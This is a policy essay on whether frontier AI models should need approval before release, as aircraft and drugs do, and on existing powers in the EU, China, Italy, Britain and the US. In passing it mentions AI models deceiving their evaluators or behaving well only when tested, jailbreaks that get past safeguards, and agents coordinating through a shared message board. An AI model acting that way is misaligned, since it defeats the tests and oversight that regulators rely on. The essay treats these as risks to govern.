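Approval in advance did not stop Volkswagen from selling diesel cars with software that detected laboratory tests and reduced emissions during them. On the road, the cars emitted far more nitrogen oxides. The software also fooled officials in the United States, which requires a certificate before sale for emissions, though not for crash safety. The fraud became public in September 2015, after researchers had measured exhaust on the road, and it involved about 11 million cars worldwide. An AI model that behaves well only when it can tell it is being tested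 would pass in the same way, and *Certified Safe* cites experiments in which language models deceived the people evaluating them.

### Aircraft: approve the design, then the factory

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) issues a type certificate for the design of an aircraft and a production certificate for the manufacturer's system for building copies of it. Each finished aircraft also needs its own airworthiness certificate.

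*Certified Safe* takes the type certificate, which the FAA issues for aircraft designs, as its main model for AI. The manufacturer approaches the FAA while the aircraft is still a proposal. They agree on a list of applicable requirements, called the certification basis, and on how the manufacturer will show that it meets each one. Ground and flight tests follow. The rules for large aircraft contain thousands of specific conditions, including one that a flight attendant must have an emergency way into the cockpit in case the pilots become incapacitated.

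Once an aircraft is in service, the FAA can issue an airworthiness directive, a binding order to inspect, repair or modify it or to fly it differently. A directive can allow months for the work or require it before the next flight. The FAA can also ground a whole fleet. On 5 January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 in flight, and the next day the FAA grounded 171 aircraft until airlines had inspected them. Investigators found that Boeing had left out four bolts at its factory. The approved design was not at fault, so the remedy was to supervise production.

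The FAA cannot check everything itself. *Certified Safe* puts the staff of the FAA's certification service at more than 1,400 for the entire American industry. So for decades the agency has authorised manufacturers' employees to check compliance on its behalf. These employees answer to the FAA for their findings, but the manufacturer pays their salaries.

The overall record is very good. *Certified Safe*, published in 2024, counts two deaths since 2010 in American commercial aviation, which has more than ten million flights a year. Another 67 people died in January 2025, after it was published, when an airliner and an army helicopter collided over Washington. But a collision with a helicopter is mainly a matter of air traffic control, so it is weak evidence of how well the FAA certifies designs.

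### Medicines: permission before the first dose

A company that wants to test a new drug on people must first send the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) its animal studies, its manufacturing details and a plan for the trial. If the FDA does not object within 30 days, the trial can begin. The agency can impose a clinical hold, which blocks a proposed trial or suspends one under way until the company has dealt with the problem.

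Trials usually have three phases. In the first, a few dozen volunteers take the drug so that researchers can study its safety and find a tolerable dose. The second involves up to several hundred patients and gives an early idea of whether the drug works. The third may involve thousands and typically compares the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment. The company and the FDA normally agree in advance on the end point, the outcome that will count as success, such as a fall in blood pressure.

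To sell the drug, the company needs "substantial evidence" from adequate and well-controlled studies that it has the effect claimed on its label. The FDA traditionally read this as requiring two convincing trials, but a 1997 law lets it accept one with other confirming evidence. Its review takes 6 to 10 months, according to *Certified Safe*, and a drug is not approved automatically if the FDA doesn't respond. Amodei says the whole regulatory process typically takes seven or eight years.

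The FDA weighs harm against benefit. It will approve a cancer drug with severe side effects if the drug prolongs life, but would refuse a headache pill with the same side effects.

One quicker route for drugs that treat serious diseases is accelerated approval, which the FDA has granted since 1992. It relies on a surrogate end point, an indirect sign of benefit such as a shrinking tumour, and the company must then confirm the real benefit. Withdrawing such an approval can take years. In 2011 the FDA gave accelerated approval to Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth. By 2019 a larger trial had failed to confirm the benefit, but the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023.

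The FDA must normally offer a company a hearing before withdrawing a drug's approval. The health secretary can suspend a drug immediately if it is an imminent hazard, but has done so only once, with the diabetes drug phenformin in 1977. Companies usually remove dangerous drugs themselves. *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (AI Now Institute, 2024), which draws on discussions among specialists in drug regulation and AI, finds that the FDA has significantly less power over a product once it is on the market. A company has a strong reason to answer the FDA's questions while it waits for permission to sell, but much less reason after approval.

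### Wrongly allowing: the Boeing 737 MAX

The FAA reviewed the 737 MAX as a change to a design it had first certified in 1967. New engines altered how the aircraft handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on a single sensor at a time. Boeing made MCAS more powerful during development and persuaded the FAA to leave it out of the pilots' manual.

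The FAA certified the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. On 29 October 2018, a faulty sensor reading activated MCAS, the aircraft's automated flight-control software, on Lion Air Flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia, killing all 189 people on board. On 10 March 2019, a false reading activated it again on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and 157 people died. China grounded the aircraft the next day. The FAA did so on 13 March and lifted its order 20 months later, on 18 November 2020.

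Boeing employees had done much of the checking for the FAA. An international panel of aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently. House investigators published a 2016 Boeing survey in which 39 percent of respondents who did this checking perceived potential undue pressure. In a January 2021 settlement with the Justice Department, Boeing admitted that two of its pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

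Delegation does not fully explain the second crash, because the first had already given the FAA evidence of the danger. In November 2018 the agency issued an emergency directive that told pilots how to counter the nose-down movements. In December its analysts estimated that, without a fix, the fleet might suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime, roughly one every two or three years. The FAA had clear authority to ground the fleet, but it let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing reworked the software. The second crash came less than five months after the first.

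*Certified Safe* suggests that Boeing may have been willing to mislead the FAA because an aircraft maker seldom needs a new type approved. Drug companies constantly need approvals, so they have more to lose from an agency's distrust. AI developers would also need approvals often, since a frontier model falls behind within about a year. That is a reason to expect better behaviour from them, though a company racing to release a model before a rival might care more about getting it approved than about future approvals.

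### Wrongly delaying: thalidomide and the drug lag

A West German company began selling the sedative thalidomide in 1957, and doctors in many countries gave it to pregnant women for morning sickness. It caused severe birth defects in more than 10,000 children. An American company applied to sell it in September 1960. Under the 1938 law, the company could have started selling the drug if the FDA had not acted within 60 days. Frances Kelsey, the medical officer who handled the application, repeatedly found it incomplete, which restarted the 60-day period each time. Her early concern was nerve damage, but in late 1961 doctors abroad linked the drug to birth defects, and the company withdrew its application in March 1962. *Certified Safe* reports 17 thalidomide births in the United States, where the company had been free to give tablets to doctors as an experiment.

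In 1962 Congress passed amendments that ended automatic approval of drugs that regulators had not objected to, brought trials under federal control and required proof that a drug works. But thalidomide did work as a sedative, and a reviewer using the old law had already kept it off the market. The episode is a strong argument for letting officials refuse approval and control trials, but hardly one for requiring proof of effectiveness.

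In a 1973 paper, *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation*, the economist Sam Peltzman estimated how much the 1962 amendments had reduced the number of new drugs. Companies introduced about 40 new drugs a year in the decade before the amendments and about 16 a year afterwards. Peltzman used the earlier relationship between new drugs and market size to predict how many would have appeared without the amendments. His prediction stayed close to the old level, so he attributed practically all of the fall to the amendments.

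He then used sales and prices to estimate the lost consumer surplus, which is how much more patients would have been willing to pay for the missing drugs than they would actually have paid. He weighed this loss against the money patients no longer wasted on useless drugs. He reasoned that if useless drugs had often fooled doctors before 1962, the doctors would have stopped prescribing many of them as they learned better, so sales of new drugs would have held up better after the law than before it. He found little difference between the two periods. He concluded that the net effect on consumers was like a 5 to 10 percent tax on their spending on drugs.

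Critics of Peltzman's calculation pointed out that the number of new drugs had begun to fall before 1962 and fell in other countries too, so some of the decline probably had other causes, such as easy discoveries running out. A 1978 comparison by Henry Grabowski, John Vernon and Lacy Glenn Thomas found that the productivity of drug research had also dropped in Britain, but less steeply than in the United States. This suggests that regulation did have an effect, but a smaller one than Peltzman estimated. Critics also objected that he counted a minor variant of an old drug the same as a breakthrough.

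His estimate of waste looks too low. When the FDA reviewed drugs introduced between 1938 and 1962, it found roughly 1,000 of some 3,400 products ineffective. Doctors had prescribed many of them for years, so steady sales were poor evidence that a drug worked.

In the 1970s, the clinical pharmacologist William Wardell compared countries and found that many drugs reached British patients years before American ones, a delay known as the "drug lag". He estimated that one of these drugs, the heart drug practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year. Practolol then turned out to damage the eyes and the lining of the abdomen, and its maker withdrew it from general use in 1975. Some of the delayed drugs did save lives, including other heart drugs of the same family. But an estimate of the harm a delay causes has to allow for the side effects that the delay would have revealed.

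According to *Certified Safe*, the FDA's median review time fell from 32.5 months in 1980 to 11 months in 2022. Fees from drug companies helped pay for the improvement, and by one estimate that AI Now Institute cites, they funded 65 percent of the agency's work in 2022. The agency negotiates the fees with the industry every five years and reports to companies on whether it met its deadlines. AI Now Institute considers this arrangement a serious weakness because it makes the FDA answerable to the companies whose drugs it reviews.

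Peltzman mainly studied the cost of proving that drugs work, and Amodei's proposal would not require anyone to prove that a model is useful. A rule confined to a few catastrophic risks should therefore cause less delay than the 1962 amendments did. AI Now Institute would have developers demonstrate benefits too, arguing that nobody can judge whether a risk is worth taking without evidence of the benefits. The FDA can justify approving a dangerous cancer drug because it has such evidence. But measuring the benefits of a model that millions of people use for different things would take far longer than testing whether it can help someone attack a power grid.

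### Do AI models have the same features?

*Certified Safe* argues that the aviation procedure suits frontier AI well. In both industries, a company starts with a design, spends heavily for some months to build something it can test, runs experiments on it and then releases it. Under its plan, a hypothetical Federal AI Administration would check a developer's security before authorising it to train a large model. During training, the agency and the developer would draw up the requirements and experiments. If the finished model passed, the agency would issue a "deployment card" stating who could use the model and under what conditions.

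Even if AI models went through similar steps, the tests might be less informative. The FDA approves a drug for particular conditions and the FAA approves an aircraft to fly within stated limits, but a general-purpose model has no comparable defined use. AI Now Institute calls an "FDA for AI" a blunt metaphor, and finds that the FDA's methods suit finished applications much better than the models they are built on. Officials can test whether a program that reads X-rays finds tumours, and *Certified Safe* notes that the FDA had approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by 2024. For the underlying models, where testers may be unable to list all the possible harms, AI Now Institute suggests looking at how financial regulators handle risks to the whole financial system.

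*Certified Safe* replies that rules for applications would not cover the theft of a newly trained model or its use inside the company, and that application regulators lack the access to judge the underlying model. Both points seem right. A medical regulator could approve the X-ray program without learning that the same model can write malware. Limiting the risks to four, as Amodei does, makes the problem more manageable, because testers can check whether a model gives serious help with a biological weapon without listing everything else it might do.

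Few **agreed tests** exist, even for a defined risk. The FAA allows a commercial space launch only if the calculated risk from certain hazards is at most one expected casualty per 10,000 launches. *Certified Safe* says that nobody can make comparable calculations for most AI risks. It leaves open whether a regulator needs them, since the rule could instead be to reduce risk as far as reasonably practicable, provided that the remaining risk is not clearly unacceptable. It describes writing a complete list of requirements, and devising experiments that show a model meets them, as harder tasks.

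Drug trials can also rely on much smaller samples than tests of a widely used model might need. If a side effect appears in none of 3,000 patients, statisticians can say with 95 percent confidence that it affects fewer than about 1 patient in 1,000. If people send a model 100 million requests a day and one in 10 million produces a disastrous answer, there will be ten disastrous answers a day. To rule out such a rate with the same confidence, testers would need about 30 million requests without a failure. They could automate much of this, and a model's failures don't take years to appear. But the test requests would have to resemble those that real users send, and nobody knows in advance what those will be.

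Aviation rules mostly address known kinds of failure. The FAA itself was created in response to a 1956 mid-air collision over the Grand Canyon, according to *Governing AI R&D*, a study of American law (Mark and Scher, 2025). AI has a much shorter history of accidents. *Certified Safe* warns of the "Lucretius problem", the mistake of assuming that nothing worse can happen than what already has, and adds that safeguards which work separately may fail together. A tester in 2024 might well have checked whether a model could hack a server but not whether hundreds of copies would organise themselves through a shared message board, as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. When an aircraft has a feature that existing rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for that aircraft, which is a useful way to handle novelty.

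The comparison is weakest on **deliberate misuse**, because people can look for ways around safeguards, unlike physical hazards such as metal fatigue. Aviation deals with hijackers mostly through passenger screening, which is separate from certifying aircraft. Medicine has a closer parallel in OxyContin, a painkiller whose tablets release an opioid slowly. The FDA approved it in 1995, and people discovered that they could crush the tablets to get the whole dose at once. Trials on patients who followed the instructions could not have measured how often others would do this. Similarly, users "jailbreak" AI models by phrasing requests to get past their safeguards, and *Certified Safe* reports that new methods appeared every month in 2024. An AI authority would therefore need testers who behave like attackers, and would have to reopen its decision when outsiders found an attack that the testers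 had missed.

**Frequent updates** are another difficulty. The molecule in a pill stays the same for decades, whereas a developer can retrain a model, connect it to new tools or alter its filters within days. Requiring a full review of every change would delay even security fixes, but with no further review, the product in use would soon differ from the one that was approved. The 737 MAX illustrates the danger of a compromise in which the company largely decides how important its own changes are. For medical devices that use AI, the FDA can approve a manufacturer's plan for future changes and how it will test them, and the manufacturer can then make those changes without a new application. This could work for frontier models when the change is a stricter filter, but not when it is a new training run, because even the developer can't describe in advance everything the resulting model will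 be able to do.

**Copying a model costs nothing**, and every copy starts out identical, so a developer needs no factory and the production certificate has no real counterpart. How easily a model can be recalled depends on who has the copies. In 1937 an American company sold a liquid medicine, Elixir Sulfanilamide, that contained a poison used as antifreeze. *Certified Safe* recounts how the FDA sent out nearly all its inspectors and chemists and retrieved 234 gallons. The company had made about 240, and the few gallons that people had already drunk killed more than 100 of them. An open-weight model is harder to recall, because a user who keeps one copy can make a million more. But a developer that keeps the weights on its own servers can withdraw a model from every customer within minutes, which no carmaker or drug company can do.

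The industry does have **few producers** at the frontier, because training is so expensive. An authority would therefore have only a handful of models to examine each year, but this advantage may not last. *Certified Safe* cites a projection that the cost of training a model with the capabilities it associates with 10^26 operations would fall from more than $150 million in 2024 to $1 million by 2028 and less than $100,000 before 2030. An authority would then have to cover many more developers or let through models that it would once have examined. The boundary of the industry is also vague, as AI Now Institute points out, because companies such as Walmart build AI systems for their own use and many others modify models they have bought.

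Even after a regulator approves a drug, doctors can decline to prescribe it and insurers can decline to pay for it. The AI Now Institute finds no comparable second safeguard in AI, where anyone with a credit card can usually buy access to a model directly.

### When the better comparison is nuclear

Amodei says the most powerful systems may come to resemble weaponisable nuclear material "perhaps relatively soon", and would then threaten all of humanity. He doesn't specify what rules would follow, and says governments should not get ahead of the evidence.

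The nuclear comparison covers two different kinds of law. The rules for power stations resemble those for aircraft. A developer needs a permit to build a reactor and a licence to operate it, Mark and Scher write, and must include features that prevent accidents. They suggest that frontier AI developers should likewise isolate their systems from outside networks and guard against the theft of models. The rules for bomb material apply much earlier, because a government controls who may possess the material, keeps account of it and guards it whether or not anyone intends to sell it. The Atomic Energy Act also lets the American government keep nuclear research secret. Mark and Scher examine a similar classification system for AI research, and expect that courts would allow it only if the government could show a direct, immediate and irreparable threat.

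If models became that dangerous, a power over public release would come too late, because a thief or a reckless employee could cause the catastrophe before anyone applied to deploy the model. A government would need to control training and the custody of the weights. For a related reason, *Certified Safe* proposes that training should require authorisation, so that the weights are protected from theft as soon as they exist.

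Physical differences make nuclear material easier to control than AI models. Bomb-grade uranium is scarce, hard to make and can be weighed by inspectors, whereas model weights are a file that a thief can copy. Advanced chips and data centres are more promising things to count, and *Certified Safe* recommends that the government track them. The fuel in most nuclear power stations is also not enriched enough to make a bomb, which lets countries trade in nuclear energy with some safety. Nobody has found a comparable way to separate safe from dangerous capabilities in AI, where the ability to find a flaw in a program helps both defenders who want to repair it and attackers who want to exploit it.

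Very strict approval can also hold back an industry. *Certified Safe* gives nuclear power as an example of regulation having this effect, although it adds that other causes, such as stagnant electricity generation, may be partly responsible.

### What transfers

The most useful features to borrow are required approval before release and the rule that the developer must produce the evidence. Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the AI Now Institute's project, has argued that people did not know much about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. A speaker in Tech Policy Press' *An FDA for AI?* says the FDA's staff built their expertise through the same process. AI tests are immature, but if governments wait for better ones before requiring approval, they might be waiting for evidence that developers have little reason to produce.

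Approval of an AI model would not justify the confidence people place in an approved drug. An authority that approved a frontier model in 2026 could honestly say only that capable testers had looked for certain dangers for a certain time and had either not found them or found the safeguards adequate. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, in the article that Encode republished, warns that government approval would create a false sense of security. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, says in the same article that developers must keep monitoring and modifying their models after release. An AI approval would therefore have to be more provisional than a drug approval, with conditions that officials could change as quickly as they can issue an airworthiness directive.

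Aviation regulators let manufacturers' employees do some of the work of certifying aircraft. AI regulators will probably delegate to developers in the same way, whether or not legislators want it, because developers employ most of the people who understand the models. After the 737 MAX crashes, it would be reckless to let a developer's employees certify a model unless officials could rerun the important tests, learn of every significant change and protect staff who objected.

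The differences above suggest that legislators should not copy any one of these systems whole. Many participants in AI Now Institute's discussions also did not want an exact copy of the drug agency, though the group neither sought nor reached a consensus. If a model stays on its developer's servers, officials could accept a fairly short review before release, because they could still order a fast and complete withdrawal. Open weights need caution closer to that of drug approval, because they cannot be retrieved after release.

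## Existing powers in the European Union, China and other countries

Under the European Union's AI Act of 2024, a developer can release a frontier model without prior approval. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can then investigate the model and tell the developer to restrict or withdraw it. This is closer to American car-safety law than to drug approval. Italy has also restricted several chatbots under privacy law. China requires something close to prior approval, mainly to control political content. The United Kingdom tests frontier models but has no legal power to stop their release.

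### Which models the AI Act covers

The Act's safety duties apply to general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model qualifies if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the European Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The law presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has such capabilities, the same figure as in Anthropic's proposal.

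A model trained with 3 × 10^25 operations is presumed to pose systemic risk, and its developer has to show from the model's actual capabilities that it does not, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). A model trained with 8 × 10^24 operations is not presumed to pose systemic risk, but the Commission can still designate it as a model that does.

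According to a recital of the EU's AI Act, a developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the training compute threshold or learning that a model will meet it. Developers plan training compute in advance, so officials may hear of a model months before its release, but the developer doesn't have to wait for their reply before releasing the model.

Article 55 of the EU AI Act, in the Future of Life Institute's edition, requires the developer to test the model, including with simulated attacks, and to assess and reduce systemic risks. The developer must also report serious incidents without undue delay and protect the model from cyberattack. An open licence does not exempt a developer from these duties, according to Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026).

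The EU AI Act's definition of systemic risk includes foreseeable harm to fundamental rights and to society as a whole, not only catastrophe. But the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act, concentrates on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation.

The Act covers only some internal deployment. Its definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* treats some internal use as placing a model on the market, such as when the model runs a process essential to a service for customers. The research model that carried out most of the Hugging Face attack could well fall outside the Act. Arab48 reports that Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, says the rules cover a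 model's whole life cycle. Her claim is easier to defend for a model on its way to market, because Article 55 requires the developer to assess risks that arise during development.

### From suspicion to recall

The Commission's AI Office has sole authority to enforce these rules, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service (2026). Its powers are in Articles 90 (expert alerts), 91 (documents), 92 (evaluations), 93 (measures against a model) and 101 (fines). *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (European Commission, 2026) specifies the procedure and adds an urgent order.

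| Step | Finding needed | Consequence for the developer |
|---|---|---|
| Alert from the scientific panel (Article 90) | The panel has "reason to suspect" a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that the model belongs in the systemic-risk class. | None yet. The Commission may investigate. |
| Request for information (Article 91) | No finding of danger or breach. | It must supply documents. |
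| Evaluation (Article 92) | The documents are insufficient to judge compliance, or the Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk. | It must give access to the model. |
| Request for mitigation (Article 93) | An evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" of a systemic risk at EU level. | It must reduce the risk. |
| Request to restrict, withdraw or recall (Article 93) | The measure is "necessary and appropriate". | It must limit or end the model's availability. |
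| Urgent interim order (implementing regulation) | There is an urgent risk of serious damage and, on first examination, a breach of the Act. | It must obey, even if the model is not yet on the market. |
| Fine (Article 101) | The developer broke the rules, or ignored a request, intentionally or negligently. | It pays up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. |

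The scientific panel has 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel*. The Commission can ignore an alert from the panel or act without one. Before an evaluation, the AI Office has to consult the AI Board, which represents the member states, but it doesn't need their consent.

In an evaluation, the Commission can demand the model's weights, its source code and the same access that the developer's own employees have. It can also make the developer switch off any logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. If it appoints outside experts, it must look into their ties to the developer over at least the previous 12 months.

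Article 93 sets a lower threshold for requesting a recall than for requesting better safeguards, even though a recall is far more drastic. The Commission can request a recall if it thinks one is necessary and appropriate, but it can request better safeguards only after an evaluation has raised serious concern. EU courts require official measures to be proportionate, so they would probably still expect strong evidence for a recall, but Article 93 doesn't specify how much.

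### Whether a request binds, and how fast it can work

A request under Article 93 is effectively binding because the Commission can fine a developer that fails to comply, though it can't itself switch off a model. The Commission can also accept a developer's offer to reduce a risk and make that offer formally binding. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) compares this with EU competition law, where companies settle investigations by promising to change their behaviour.

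The maximum fine, three percent of annual turnover, equals about 11 days of a company's total revenue, or about 55 days of its European revenue if it earns a fifth of its revenue in Europe. A company that expected to keep a forbidden model on sale for six months might find the fine worth paying if it were sure of paying only once. The Commission could presumably start a new case if the company kept defying it, but nobody has tested this.

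The ordinary procedure is too slow to stop most releases. Suppose the developer in the earlier example finishes its model on 1 March 2027 and plans to sell it from 1 April, but an evaluator reports on 20 March that users can bypass the model's filters. Under product-safety rules that the Act adopts, the developer normally has at least ten working days to respond before the Commission takes a measure under Article 93. If the Commission wrote to the company on 22 March, those ten days would end after the release. Officials can skip this step in an emergency, but they would still need evidence within days.

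The Commission could stop this release with an interim order, but only if it found both an urgent risk and an apparent breach, such as a failure to reduce a known danger. It would have no ground for the order if the developer had carried out all its duties, even if the model was dangerous. If the Commission did nothing by 1 April, the developer could release the model, because the release does not require prior approval.

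The implementing regulation's legal basis is open to challenge. The Commission adopted it under provisions that let the Commission set the arrangements for evaluations and the procedure for fines. A developer could argue that only the EU's legislature could grant a power as important as keeping a product off the market. The Commission could answer that Article 93 already allows it to restrict a model, and that the regulation merely provides for urgent cases.

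Before the Commission imposes a fine, it must send the developer its preliminary findings, allow at least 21 days for a written reply and give access to the file. The developer can challenge the fine in the Court of Justice of the European Union, which can cancel, reduce or increase it. A request under Article 93 is harder to challenge, because the EU courts annul only acts with binding legal effects. The developer could argue that a request is binding because refusing it can lead to a fine. This argument seems strong, but no court has ruled on it. Going to court doesn't by itself suspend a measure, so a model could stay off the European market during the case unless the court granted interim relief.

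Even a successful order would only remove a model from the EU market. The model would keep running elsewhere, and criminals outside Europe could still use it to attack European targets. The order also could not retrieve copies of published weights.

### What the Commission has done with its powers

The duties on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Providers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to bring those models into compliance.

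The year without enforcement affected the Commission's access to a frontier model in the spring of 2026. Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because it could help hackers, and the Commission held several meetings with the company but had not obtained the model by May, according to Brussels Signal's *EU bans AI nudifier apps and delays wider AI Act rules* (2026). A spokesperson said that from August the AI Office would ensure it got access where needed. Britain's AI Security Institute, which had no power to demand access, had published its test results for the same model in April.

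The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August 2026 (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) reports that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia received them. The number asked about dangerous capabilities may be smaller. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes one set of requests about safety and security and another about copyright and training data, and it attributes the figure of more than 30 to the copyright set. The Commission has not named the recipients.

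The timing of the EU's requests for information suggested a response to that summer's security failures at OpenAI and Anthropic. Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) describes the requests as a step before any formal investigation. On 11 September, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen's *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (2026) notes that the Commission had not previously raised a recall in public in connection with particular incidents. The Commission is also building its own secure test environments so that it need not rely on developers' claims, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

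By 11 October the Commission was reviewing the companies' replies. As of early December 2026, no evaluation under Article 92, request under Article 93, interim order or fine under the general-purpose model rules was publicly known. On the European Commission's website, the AI Office calls technical talks with developers its "first tool of choice", so some activity may be confidential.

Four months is a short time by the Commission's standards. After the Digital Services Act began to apply to the largest online platforms in August 2023, the Commission opened a formal case against X within months, but Christoph notes that none of the early cases led to a fine in the first year. The AI Office also seems to have too few staff for its task. Christoph cites a report by the policy organisation Pour Demain that recommended at least 160 staff by 2030 to supervise general-purpose models. A small team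 can read documents from 30 companies, but it would struggle to examine several frontier models at once.

### China: approval for public services

China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. This requirement covers most chatbots for the general public. Filing is in practice a form of pre-approval, because the regulator reviews the application and lists the service only if it is satisfied. A provincial office checks the application first, and the process can take months.

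The detailed tests come from a technical document that a national standards committee issued in February 2024. It lists 31 risks in five groups, which include violations of "core socialist values", discrimination, infringement of other people's rights and inaccurate answers. The company must prepare at least 2,000 test questions, test the model on at least 1,000 of them and get acceptable answers to at least 90 percent of those. The model must also refuse at least 95 percent of a set of forbidden questions and no more than 5 percent of a set of harmless ones. A national standard with a similar structure replaced the document in November 2025.

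These thresholds make sense for politically embarrassing answers, which a company can correct afterwards, but not for catastrophic risk. A 95 percent refusal rate would allow a model to give useful help with a biological weapon in one conversation out of twenty, which would be extremely dangerous. The committee told developers to pay attention to longer-term dangers, such as models that deceive people, copy themselves or help to make biological weapons, but it set no pass mark for them.

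China's regulator had listed 302 services by the end of 2024, so pre-approval has not stopped the country from developing a large AI industry. This is some evidence against the claim that any approval rule would cripple American developers. The evidence is limited because the regulator doesn't publish its refusals, and outsiders can't count the models it delayed or discouraged. The comparison is also imperfect because developers can fix many political answers with filters, while removing a model's ability to find software flaws would be much harder.

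The rule applies only to services offered to the public in mainland China. It exempts organisations that develop or use a model without offering it to the public there, so a company can train a model, use it internally and offer it abroad without filing. The Chinese company DeepSeek published the weights of its R1 model in January 2025, and the filing system gives the regulator no control over copies that people run abroad.

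### Italy: orders on privacy grounds

Italy's data-protection authority, the Garante, has restricted at least three chatbots under the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's privacy law. It acted against Replika, a companion app, in February 2023, and later against ChatGPT and DeepSeek. The Garante's orders, like the American order of June 2026, relied on powers that legislators had not written to deal with dangerous AI models.

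On 30 March 2023 the Garante, Italy's data protection authority, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. It objected that OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no apparent legal basis for collecting so much of it to train its models, and did not check users' ages. It was also concerned that ChatGPT gave false information about people, but it did not claim that the model could help cause a catastrophe.

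OpenAI blocked Italian users the next day. In April the Garante set out the changes it required, and ChatGPT returned on 28 April, after four weeks. By then OpenAI had published more information about its use of data, given people a way to object to training on their data, and added an age check. OpenAI did not have to make the underlying model less capable. In December 2024 the Garante fined OpenAI €15 million over the same matters, and OpenAI said it would appeal.

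The order worked quickly because OpenAI ran the service and chose to obey, but users found ways around it. *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), by the economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, compared the output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries. The Italians' output fell by about half in the first two working days and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians used tools for bypassing internet blocks much more. The economic cost was therefore probably small and brief, but partly because the ban was easy to evade, and a determined attacker would have evaded it too.

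On 28 January 2025, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, asked DeepSeek what personal data it collected, where it stored the data and whether it used them for training. DeepSeek replied that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante found this answer wholly insufficient and ordered the company to stop processing Italian users' data immediately. The app had already disappeared from Apple's and Google's Italian stores. The order had no end date, and there seems to be no public record that the Garante has lifted it.

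That order concerned the company's handling of personal data, not the model itself. Italians could still lawfully download DeepSeek's published weights and run them on their own computers, or use the model through another company's service. This was reasonable for protecting privacy, since a model running on a user's own computer sends nothing to China. The same order would not have kept attackers from using the model for cyberattacks, because it restricted the ordinary app while leaving them free to download the weights and remove the safeguards.

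### The United Kingdom: tests without a veto

Britain's AI Security Institute has some of the best public evidence on what frontier models can do, but it depends on developers' cooperation. No British statute requires a company to submit a model to the institute or to delay a release because of the institute's findings. British regulators have other powers that could affect chatbots. The Information Commissioner, who enforces privacy law, warned Snap in October 2023 that it might have to stop offering its My AI chatbot in Britain because the company had not properly assessed the privacy risks, especially to children. Snap carried out a new assessment, and the commissioner closed the case in 2024 without issuing an order. Under the Online Safety Act, the communications regulator Ofcom can ask a court to block access to some services in serious cases, but the Act deals with illegal content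 and the protection of children.

In its 2024 election manifesto, Britain's Labour Party promised binding rules for the companies developing the most powerful AI models. In the King's Speech that July, which set out its plans, the new Labour government said only that it would seek to establish "appropriate legislation". In November 2024 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said the government would make the developers' voluntary testing agreements legally binding within a year, but it did not introduce a bill in that time. By December 2025 more than 100 parliamentarians had backed a campaign by ControlAI, an advocacy group, for binding regulation of the most powerful systems.

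Some British proposals for an AI law would not create a power to block deployment. A bill that Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer, reintroduced in March 2025 would set up an AI Authority, mainly to coordinate existing regulators and look for gaps in their powers. Turning the voluntary agreements into law would be valuable because it would secure the institute's access to models, but a company could still release a model after a bad test result unless Parliament also gave someone the power to stop it.

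Ministers have a practical reason to hesitate over a veto, because the institute gets its access to models through good relations with a few companies, most of them American. A veto might make these companies less willing to share unreleased models, or lead them to launch later in Britain. But a company is most likely to end a voluntary arrangement when it expects the tests to go badly.

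## How the US government restricted models in 2026 without a licensing law

No American statute requires a developer to get permission before releasing an AI model. In June 2026 President Trump signed an order disclaiming any mandatory licensing of AI. Later that month his administration used an export-control letter to force two Anthropic models out of use, then asked OpenAI to limit the release of one of its models.

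### The order of 2 June

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), deals mostly with defending government and private computer systems against attack, but its third section concerns frontier models. The order gave agencies 60 days, until 1 August, to create a classified test of models' hacking abilities and a voluntary framework for early government access to models.

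The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, after consulting other officials, how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model". Developers can't work out this threshold from public documents, though officials may share their assessments with them. The test covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon but was poor at hacking would fall outside the order.

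The access period of up to 30 days comes before even a limited release to trusted partners, so officials could see a model long before the public does. A draft from May reportedly allowed 90 days. If a company planned to give partners access on 1 September and everyone else on 1 October, it could give officials access on 2 August, 60 days before the public release. The framework would also let the developer and the government choose the trusted partners together.

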